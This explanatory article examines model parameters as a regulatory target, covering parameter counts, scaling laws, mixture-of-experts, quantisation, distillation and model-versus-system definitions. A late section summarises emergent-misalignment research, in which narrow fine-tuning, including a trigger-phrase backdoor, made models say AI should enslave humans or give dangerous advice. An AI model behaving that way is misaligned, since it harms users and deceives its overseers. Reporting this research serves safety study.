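# Model parameters as a governance target

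## What model parameters are and why regulators look at the stage that produces them

Model parameters are the numbers in an artificial intelligence (AI) model that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has billions of them. Most parameters are weights, numbers that the model multiplies its inputs by, and legal texts often use the two words interchangeably. "Model weights" usually means the whole set of trained values, stored in a file that anyone with access can copy.

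Since 2023, governments, legislatures and courts have attached duties to model parameters. Some rules use the number of parameters to measure a model's size. Others require developers to guard the parameter file or control who may receive it. Courts have had to decide whether parameters contain the material a model was trained on. All of this focuses the law on the stage when a company has trained a model but most of the people it will affect have not yet encountered it. Whether the law should act at that stage depends a good deal on how parameters work.

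### A model with two parameters

Take a courier firm that wants to predict how long a delivery will take. Its model multiplies the distance by one number, multiplies the number of stops by another, and adds the results:

$$\text{minutes} = w_1 \times \text{kilometres} + w_2 \times \text{stops}$$

The parameters are $w_1$ and $w_2$. Suppose they start at 1 and 3. For a trip of 2 kilometres with 1 stop, the model predicts 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 minutes, but the trip took 10. The prediction is 5 minutes too low, so the squared error, a common measure of how wrong a model is, equals 25.

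The firm starts a training step by calculating how fast the squared error would change if each parameter moved slightly. For this formula, the rate is twice the error times the input, which gives 2 × (−5) × 2 = −20 for $w_1$ and 2 × (−5) × 1 = −10 for $w_2$. Both rates are negative, so raising either parameter reduces the error, and raising $w_1$ reduces it twice as fast. The firm then moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, by a small fraction of its rate, here 0.05. That takes $w_1$ from 1 to 2 and $w_2$ from 3 to 3.5. The model now predicts 2 × 2 + 3.5 × 1 = 7.5 minutes, and the squared error has dropped from 25 to 6.25. The firm then repeats the process with the next delivery record.

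A language model learns from text in much the same way. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), then the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly.

In the courier's case only $w_1$ and $w_2$ are parameters. The formula is the architecture, the delivery records are the training data, and the fraction 0.05 is a setting called the learning rate. People choose all three, and the values of $w_1$ and $w_2$ are calculated from them. Usage is looser in practice. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, uses "architectural parameters" for things like the number of layers and "parameter settings" for the learning rate. Engineers often call such choices hyperparameters to distinguish them from parameters such as $w_1$ and $w_2$. A statute that used "parameter"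 without defining it would leave room for dispute over its meaning.

### From two parameters to 175 billion

Most current language models have an architecture called the transformer, which passes text through a stack of layers. A list of numbers represents each token on its way through the stack, and the length of that list is the model's width. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an approximate count of the parameters in such a stack:

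$$N \approx 12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$$

The 12 is the sum of 4 from each layer's attention part and 8 from its feed-forward part. The attention part, which combines information from different tokens, has four square grids of weights with sides equal to the model's width, for a total of 4 × width² weights. The feed-forward part, which processes every token separately, has two grids that measure the width by four times the width, which adds 8 × width². The approximation leaves out some minor terms. It also works for the transformers in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which have three feed-forward grids in each layer with a long side of 8/3 times the width, because 3 × 8/3 is also 8.

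In addition to the layers, the model has a vocabulary table, with one row of numbers for each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The layers hold 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 173.9 billion parameters, and the vocabulary table holds another 0.6 billion. A small table for the position of each token in the text adds 25 million. The total is 174.6 billion, the same figure as in OpenAI's training calculations, which the company rounds to 175 billion.

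Researchers have not always counted parameters the same way. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary table, while the 2022 study known as Chinchilla included it. Leaving it out changes GPT-3's total by less than half a percent. In the smallest model of the same family, the table accounts for about 39 million of 125 million parameters, nearly a third. A rule with a low parameter threshold would have to specify whether the table counts.

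A model's file size is roughly its parameter count multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each parameter. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview, gives a figure of 700 gigabytes because it assumes four bytes each. Either version was far too big for the memory of a single graphics processor when GPT-3 appeared, but an ordinary portable drive can hold it. The filtered web text that supplied most of GPT-3's training material came to 570 gigabytes.

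The count also enters the standard estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The estimate is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which gives 4 more. For GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens, the product is 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The estimate ignores part of the attention arithmetic, typically less than a tenth of the total for models of that generation.

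Models of very different sizes can take similar amounts of compute to train. OpenAI's table lists a GPT-3 variant with 2.65 billion parameters and RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with 355 million. The GPT-3 variant is more than seven times larger, but it took $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to train, compared with $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ for RoBERTa-Large, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Some models also use only a portion of their parameters on each token, so their compute depends on the active parameters, and the total count overstates it. In T5, a Google model in the same table, half the parameters are active at a time, so the multiplier falls from 6 to 3. Parameter count and compute can therefore rank two models differently, which matters when a legislature has to choose one of them as a measure of size. Research on scaling laws examines how well either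 one tracks what a model can do.

### Inputs, model-building and use

US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. To help organize this legislation, *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven kinds of actor on whom a law can place duties. Chip makers, cloud computing providers and data suppliers provide the inputs. Companies that deploy applications, the platforms that support them and end users are involved at the use stage. The model developer comes between these two groups and carries out the model-building stage, sometimes called the processing stage, in which parameters get their values.

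Developers usually build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the developer starts with arbitrary parameter values and trains the model on a very large and varied body of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, for example. In fine-tuning, someone trains a working model further, generally on far less data and for a narrower purpose. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) mentions a language model that researchers fine-tuned on labelled examples of propaganda so that it could detect propaganda. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the parameters but not their number.

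Fine-tuning can be very cheap, and people other than the original developer can do it. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on sample answers from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. AI companies also let customers fine-tune models for their own tasks. Building and using a model are therefore less separate than a three-stage diagram suggests, because different people can return a model to the building stage many times.

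A model's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay the same, and a rule about parameters does not cover improvements made this way. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on predicting the last word of a passage. With only an instruction, it got 76.2% right. When the researchers put a few solved examples before the question, it got 86.4% right without further training.

### When a rule acts and when someone checks

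In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) argue for regulating models after training but before deployment. They write about algorithms that make decisions, such as a bank's model for approving loans, and they sort rules by the stage each governs. An ex-ante rule applies before training, for instance a ban on using certain personal characteristics as inputs. An ex-interim rule applies to the trained model before deployment, for instance a requirement that it pass a stress test. An ex-post rule applies to results, for instance a penalty for unequal lending.

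They distinguish the stage that a rule governs from the time when a regulator checks compliance. For example, a ban on using race as an input governs the stage before training, but a regulator might not investigate until loan approvals show a racial gap. The check can come after the stage that the rule governs, but not before it.

A trained model is a mathematical object, so a regulator can run it on test cases before it makes real decisions. Outcomes are harder to judge a firm by, because they depend partly on events outside its control. A lender with a sensible model can still see many borrowers default in a recession, and a penalty for defaults then punishes bad luck. Regulators have little alternative to judging outcomes when human loan officers make the decisions, since no full description of how the officers will decide exists beforehand.

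Gillis and colleagues put numbers on this in a small example. A lender chooses between a risky and a conservative lending policy. One time in four, its training data show that hard times are certain. Otherwise the odds of good times are two in three. The lender always earns more from the risky policy. The regulator also prefers the risky policy when the outlook is good, because more people get credit, but wants the conservative one when hard times are certain. The expected results, in arbitrary units, are these:

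| What the regulator does | Benefit to the regulator | Profit to the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 |
| Bans the risky policy before training | 2 | 2.5 |
| Punishes bad outcomes heavily | 2 | 2.5 |
| Checks the trained model before use | 2.75, less the cost of the check | 3.75 |
| Checks how the lender chose the model, only after a bad outcome | 2.75, less a quarter of that cost | 3.75 |

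The ban is too rigid because it forbids the risky policy even when everyone would want it. The heavy penalty makes the lender choose the conservative policy in all conditions. Only a check that considers what the training data showed leads the lender to the right policy, whether that is the risky one or the conservative one, and the check costs less if the regulator runs it only after a bad outcome.

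The advantage is easily lost, though. Gillis and colleagues point out that a lighter penalty, one that takes away the lender's profit instead of imposing a large loss, would deter the risky policy only when hard times are certain. By their figures, the regulator then gets the full 2.75 without inspecting any model. They respond that penalties after the fact work less well when the future is less predictable than in the example and the firm's possible losses are limited. So the case for inspecting the model early rests on harms that are too large for the firm to pay for or too serious to wait for. For a modest, reversible harm, a well-chosen fine may work as well.

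The example also makes the regulator's job look too easy, because the two lending policies are simple to tell apart. Gillis and colleagues concede that with a complex model the regulator may see only a simplified description, and that the check would be useless if the description didn't distinguish the risky policy from the conservative one. A general-purpose language model is harder to check because it has no fixed task to judge it against, whereas a loan model has one task and a regulator knows roughly what a bad loan looks like.

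### The case for acting on model-building

Anderljung and colleagues made the argument for general-purpose models in a 2023 white paper. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which its proposals would have covered. The paper describes three problems. The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone predicting or noticing them. The deployment safety problem is that safeguards on a model in public use can fail against determined users. The proliferation problem is that capable models can spread quickly to people beyond any regulator's reach.

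Model-building is an attractive stage to regulate partly because few companies do it at the highest level, so a regulator has few developers to oversee. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Curl and Rozenshtein add that a security flaw in a base model can pass into the applications that other companies build on it, so one repair by the developer may prevent the need for many later.

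Proliferation weakens this argument over time. According to the white paper, other developers commonly matched or improved on a newly announced model within one to two years. DeepMind appears to have had Gopher, a language model that beat GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The short list includes only the firms that are currently ahead. Rules for those firms can delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give others time to prepare, but they will not cover everyone who has it a few years later.

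A regulator can also test a finished model before it hurts anybody, an advantage that Gillis and colleagues value highly. But unexpected capabilities seriously limit this testing, because a language model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all, and users keep finding new ones after release. Users discovered, for example, that telling a model to reason step by step can make it much better at solving problems. Years after GPT-3's release, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Access to a calculator or a search engine also extends what a model can do without changing its parameters.

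Curl and Rozenshtein have other doubts about testing models before release. They argue that nobody has a satisfactory definition of "safe enough", and that developers may learn to tune a model to pass the required tests without making it safer. Testing can go wrong even when developers have good intentions. OpenAI's researchers tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug caused the filter to miss some. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they could only estimate how far the remaining questions had distorted the scores. A test before release is valuable for finding the dangers its designers had in mind, but passing it is weak evidence that a model is free of dangers they did not think of.

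The argument from copying is stronger. Gillis and colleagues compare regulating algorithms with regulating cars in the United States, where the authorities certify a design before production and can order a recall if it proves unsafe. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can similarly withdraw or retrain it, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that other people hold. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the file on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. The Stanford team later took its own LLaMA-based model offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code and documentation for rebuilding it remained public.

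Anderljung and colleagues note that a thief can also take the weights before the developer has released anything. A rule that begins at the product launch comes too late to prevent such a theft, so regulators who want to prevent it have to impose the duty by the time the weights exist, which means during model-building.

The deployment safety problem weakens the case for regulating development, because whether an output does harm often depends on a setting that the developer cannot see. A model that can write a company's internal newsletter can also write propaganda. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that if hundreds of applications contain the same freely available model, it may be unfair to blame its maker when one of them fails. Anderljung and colleagues themselves want rules for development, deployment and what happens afterwards. Their argument gives good grounds for placing some duties on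 developers, especially where severe harm could follow if the parameters spread beyond the developer's control, but much weaker grounds for holding developers responsible for everything that others do with a model.

### Where the model ends

A law that divides duties between those who build a model and those who use it has to define what the model is. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed many regulations, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of them vague about the boundary between model and system.

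They propose defining a model as "trained parameters and their architecture". A system would then be one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. The definition of a model has to include the architecture because parameters are useless without it. In the courier example, nobody can use the numbers 2 and 3.5 to predict anything without knowing which of them multiplies the kilometres.

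The proposal builds on a description by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many AI laws have borrowed. According to the OECD, a model's parameters change during the build phase and usually stay fixed after deployment. Sun and colleagues use this to decide which parts of a chatbot belong to the model. The weights do. So does an adapter, a small set of additional trained weights attached to a finished model to fine-tune it, because it consists of trained parameters and cannot work alone. The model does not include the user's question, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation (the system prompt), or a database that the chatbot consults while it answers.

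The boundary between a model and the system built on it matters because different companies often control each. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that the ability to write sexual content came with that model. The court looked at what they had added, including altered system prompts and the configuration of safety constraints, and held them responsible. The developers appealed. Sun and colleagues reach the same result as the court with their own argument, which is that the developers had changed the system but not the model, so the developers were responsible for the conduct at issue.

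Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 shows the opposite difficulty. Its data protection authority restricted the service, partly because it found no proper legal basis for OpenAI's use of personal data in training. The service resumed after OpenAI added notices and new rights for users, but the company did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated personal data from earlier training. The order applied to the system, although part of the complaint concerned the model. OpenAI controlled both, but if one company had run the service and another had trained the model, the order could have applied to a company with no power to change the parameters.

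The definition does not settle some hard cases. Many products include filters that block harmful outputs, and some of these filters are themselves trained models with parameters. Sun and colleagues list filters as possibly part of the model in one place and treat them as part of the system in another. Companies' own documents are also inconsistent about the distinction. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that belong to the product. The definition also does not settle how much fine-tuning turns an existing model into a new one, with a new company responsible for it. The amount of computation is a poor guide, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while a much longer run may change its behaviour less.

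### Count, file and content

Lawmakers and courts deal with the number of parameters, the file that stores them, and the values themselves. A legislature that wants to cover large models and spare small ones can set a threshold by parameter count, though several rules now use training compute instead. Lawmakers can also require a developer to protect the file from theft or to obtain a licence before sending it abroad, and they can debate whether anyone should be free to publish it. If a model can reproduce a passage from its training text, a court may have to decide whether the parameter values contain a copy of that passage, even though nobody could find it by reading the numbers.

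A change in one of these need not affect the others. Fine-tuning can change the values throughout a model without changing the number of parameters. Storing GPT-3 at four bytes per parameter instead of two doubles the file size but adds no parameters. A thief who copies all 350 gigabytes of GPT-3 increases the number of people who have the parameters, while their count and values stay the same.

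## How the number and the values of parameters relate to capability and risk

The number of parameters in a language model was once a fairly good guide to what the model could do. The evidence came from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2020 trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. They measured this by the loss, which training is designed to reduce. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

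When the models had plenty of data and enough training, the loss depended on the parameter count $N$ in a very regular way:

$$L(N) \approx \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Researchers call a formula of this kind a scaling law. Doubling the parameter count multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. The loss falls reliably but slowly, and halving it through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The arrangement of the parameters had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

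Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did roughly that. By early 2022 the largest models included Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters, Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, all trained on about as much text as GPT-3. Because the models had similar architectures and nearly the same amount of training data, they differed mainly in size, and people had good reason to rank them by it.

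### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that these models were too large for the compute used to train them. The team trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed amounts of compute, which meant giving the larger models less text. The smallest models did badly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because they were trained on too little text. The best size was in between and grew roughly with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 3.2 times as large and is trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

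The earlier advice differed partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues measured shorter training runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took the results for shorter training from partway through. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model stopped partway through a long schedule scores worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, which biased the earlier estimates towards larger models. Kaplan and colleagues also left the vocabulary table out of their parameter counts, which contributed to the difference.

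The DeepMind team summarised their results in a formula with two variables, the parameter count $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the added loss from having too little text. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

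These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. There were two causes. The fitting program had stopped too early because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. The team had also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to make the predictions inaccurate. The corrected constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

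The correction matters most when someone uses the formula to choose a model's size. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest where a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in tokens would each reduce it by the same amount, which is where $\alpha A / N^{\alpha} = \beta B / D^{\beta}$. For the compute DeepMind used to train Gopher, the original fit gives an optimal size of about 40 billion parameters, while the corrected fit gives about 72 billion, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens.

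DeepMind had meanwhile trained Chinchilla, a model of almost exactly that size. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. The predicted losses below use the corrected constants. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with exam-like questions in 57 subjects, and guessing would score 25%.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
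| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is 0.031 higher than Gopher's because it is smaller, but 0.057 lower because it was trained on more text. At Gopher's size and amount of training text, 1% more text would have reduced the loss nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters, while at Chinchilla's the two reductions are almost equal. The comparison is slightly uneven because Chinchilla used about a sixth more compute according to the rule. But if Gopher had been given that extra compute to train on more text, the formula predicts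 that this would have closed less than a third of the gap in loss between the two models.

Despite a difference of only 0.026 in loss, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also passed the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023, more than a year before that date. A rule that set duties by parameter count in 2022 would have imposed stricter duties on Gopher, the larger but weaker model.

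*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its guidance of about 20 training tokens per parameter. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, this ratio is best only for a developer who wants the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users also has to pay for every answer, and a smaller model is cheaper to run, so the company has a reason to make its model smaller than the ratio recommends and train it for longer.

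### Total and active parameters

Most large open-weight models of 2026 use a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the whole feed-forward part of each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that part with many smaller networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an earlier open-weight model with 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token.

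Later models use a much smaller fraction. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, published when the company released the weights in July. The figures below come from Moonshot AI's model documentation, *Kimi K3*; two technical reports by the Chinese company DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026); and, for the French company Mistral, Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

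| Open-weight model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | 16 billion when writing, 8 billion when reading | about 2–3% when writing |
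| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 60% more total parameters than Mistral Large 4 but the same number of active parameters. The total determines how much memory the model needs and has some effect on how much information it can store, while the active count determines how much arithmetic goes into each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is even harder to classify by size, because it uses twice as many parameters to write a token as to read one, and because DeepSeek's headline figure excludes a lookup memory of 196 billion trained values that the model accesses sparsely. A statute would have to specify whether those values count toward the total.

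Estimates of training compute also depend on whether total or active parameters are counted. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash, which has 16 billion active parameters, on 45 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives about $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for pre-training. An ordinary transformer that used all 552 billion parameters on every token would have needed $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about 35 times as much. The EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP lies between the two figures. The lower estimate omits some attention arithmetic and all training after pre-training, but it is much closer to the actual figure. A regulator who knew only the total parameter count and the number of tokens would therefore wrongly place this model above the threshold.

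### Fewer bits, better teachers and longer answers

Parameter count used to roughly indicate the hardware a model needed, because each parameter took two or four bytes. Quantisation, which stores each value in fewer bits, has weakened that connection too. Four bits allow only 16 possible values. For example, if three neighbouring weights are 0.31, −0.12 and 0.68, a program can store the shared scale 0.1 once and then the whole numbers 3, −1 and 7, which stand for 0.3, −0.1 and 0.7. The stored weights are slightly inaccurate, but the model has as many parameters as before.

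Two models with the same number of parameters can differ by a factor of four in file size, depending on how precisely their parameters are stored, and the smaller file is easier to run and to steal. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its file takes up 1.56 terabytes according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), or about 4.5 bits per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, the file would take up 5.6 terabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists the model's format as MXFP4, a four-bit format in which small blocks of values share a scale. The scales, and any values stored more precisely, account for the extra half bit. Developers can also mix precisions within one model. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores its experts in four bits and most of its other weights in eight.

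Distillation lets a small model (the student) acquire abilities that a larger one (the teacher) got through expensive training. The Stanford team that fine-tuned LLaMA in 2023 used the simplest form, training the student on the teacher's answers. A developer with fuller access to the teacher can also use the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Ordinary text contains only the word that came next. A teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 90% as the capital of Australia and "Sydney" 6%, so the student also learns which mistakes are plausible. In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token.

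*Distillation Scaling Laws* found that when a strong teacher model already exists, distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Below that amount, some of the student's ability comes from compute that someone else spent on the teacher. Neither the student's parameter count nor the compute of its own training run reflects that compute.

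Better training data has a similar effect. DeepSeek compared V4.1-Flash with the older V4-Pro, both before any fine-tuning. V4.1-Flash matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and did 5–10% better on tests that DeepSeek had held back. It did so with a third of the total parameters (nearly half if the lookup memory is included) and a quarter of the active ones. DeepSeek partly credits better training data. For the later training, it reports no new algorithms, only larger and better sets of tasks.

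A model can also do more with the same parameters by generating more tokens before it answers. V4.1-Flash uses about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP to write a 500-token answer, at two operations per active parameter for each token. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much compute. DeepSeek trained the model to work at different levels of effort that users can choose between. Choosing a higher level changes neither the parameter count nor the training compute, but the model may then solve problems it would otherwise get wrong.

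Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still recommend counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning the language models they knew of usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14%. That reasoning is now dated, because DeepSeek describes steadily scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. DeepSeek trains its models this way on a very large supply of automatically generated tasks.

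### Small models that beat large ones

In *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), Gupta, Walker and colleagues argued that parameter counts are a "red herring" for regulators. Their main example is image segmentation, in which a model marks the part of a picture that shows a given object. On a standard test of how closely the marked area overlaps the correct one, Google's PaliGemma scored 73.4 with 3 billion parameters, while UniLSeg scored 81.7 with 170 million. They also plotted the MMLU accuracy of leading open language models against their parameter counts and found that larger models did not necessarily do better.

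The segmentation example shows that a small model can excel at one task, but not that it can match a large model at everything, because UniLSeg specializes in segmentation while PaliGemma is a general model that can also segment images. Excelling at one task matters to regulators, because a model that excelled at only one dangerous task would still be dangerous. The MMLU comparison is more relevant to general capability because it covers general models, but those models also differ in their data and training methods. Scaling laws do not predict that a larger model will outperform a smaller one trained differently.

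Some of their other evidence bears on the question only indirectly. They note that within a year, researchers raised accuracy on an image classification test from 81.8% to 84.4% while reducing the computation from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. Those operation counts must be for running a model on one image, because training takes vastly more. The evidence therefore shows that models became more efficient to use, but thresholds measure training compute.

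Results from 2026 show much more clearly than earlier ones that a model can match another with far more parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters outside its lookup memory, reasons about as well as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, and is better at visual reasoning and reading professional charts. It also matches the leading closed-weight models on several standard tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. These are broad comparisons between general-purpose models, so specialization in a narrow task doesn't explain the result.

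Size still matters, however. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash falls behind much larger models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge, and behind the largest closed-weight systems at working with images overall. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn a method of reasoning with relatively few parameters, but needs many to store a large body of specialised facts. If so, parameter count may remain a better guide to dangers that require a lot of knowledge, such as help with an obscure laboratory procedure, than to those that probably require much less, such as persuasive propaganda.

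### Models with the same count and different values

Mistral publicly previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released its weights about three weeks later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company kept training the model in between, and that its scores in coding and cyber defence rose. The training changed the values of the model's parameters, while their number stayed at a trillion.

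The values also determine how a model tends to behave, which can vary independently of its ability. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 pieces of text with Chinchilla and compared them with Gopher's for toxic language. Chinchilla's average toxicity score was 0.087 and Gopher's was 0.081, a negligible difference, although Chinchilla was clearly the more capable model. In a 2025 experiment, fine-tuning made a model behave far worse without any attempt to make it more capable.

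In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Emergent misalignment is the name for this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

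Other versions of the experiment narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for teaching a computer security class. This suggests that the flawed code alone was not enough and that the apparent intention to deceive the user mattered. In another version, the model learned to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present.

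The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose partly because they brought out interesting answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect was also weaker in the open-weight models they tested, and a model that talks about enslaving humanity in a chat will not necessarily act on the idea when it has access to tools. But even 6% is a high rate for a product with millions of users, and the intervention was small.

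Follow-up work made the effect stronger and easier to produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice instead of code. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and reproduced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. In a larger model, they produced it with a single adapter of the smallest possible kind, without changing any of the original weights. OpenAI's researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect.

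A developer, a customer or a thief can make a well-behaved model behave badly using a negligible amount of compute. Neither this change nor its repair alters the parameter count much, if at all, so a regulator cannot detect either one from the count.

### Why regulators have to test

Inspecting a model's parameter values is useful when each value has a clear meaning. In the courier firm's model, the first parameter is the number of minutes per kilometre, and anyone can see whether 2 is a sensible value. No single parameter in a large language model has a meaning of that kind, so inspecting the values one by one does not show whether the model is dangerous. A piece of knowledge or a habit usually depends on many parameters together, and each parameter contributes to many pieces of knowledge and habits.

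The amount of difference between two model files does not show how differently the models behave. Each layer of GPT-3, for example, calculates 49,152 intermediate numbers in its feed-forward part. Swapping any two of them, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, changes the file but not the model's answers. There are an enormous number of possible rearrangements, so two files can look quite different and still produce the same behaviour. The experiments with adapters show that a very small addition can change a model's answers to many kinds of questions.

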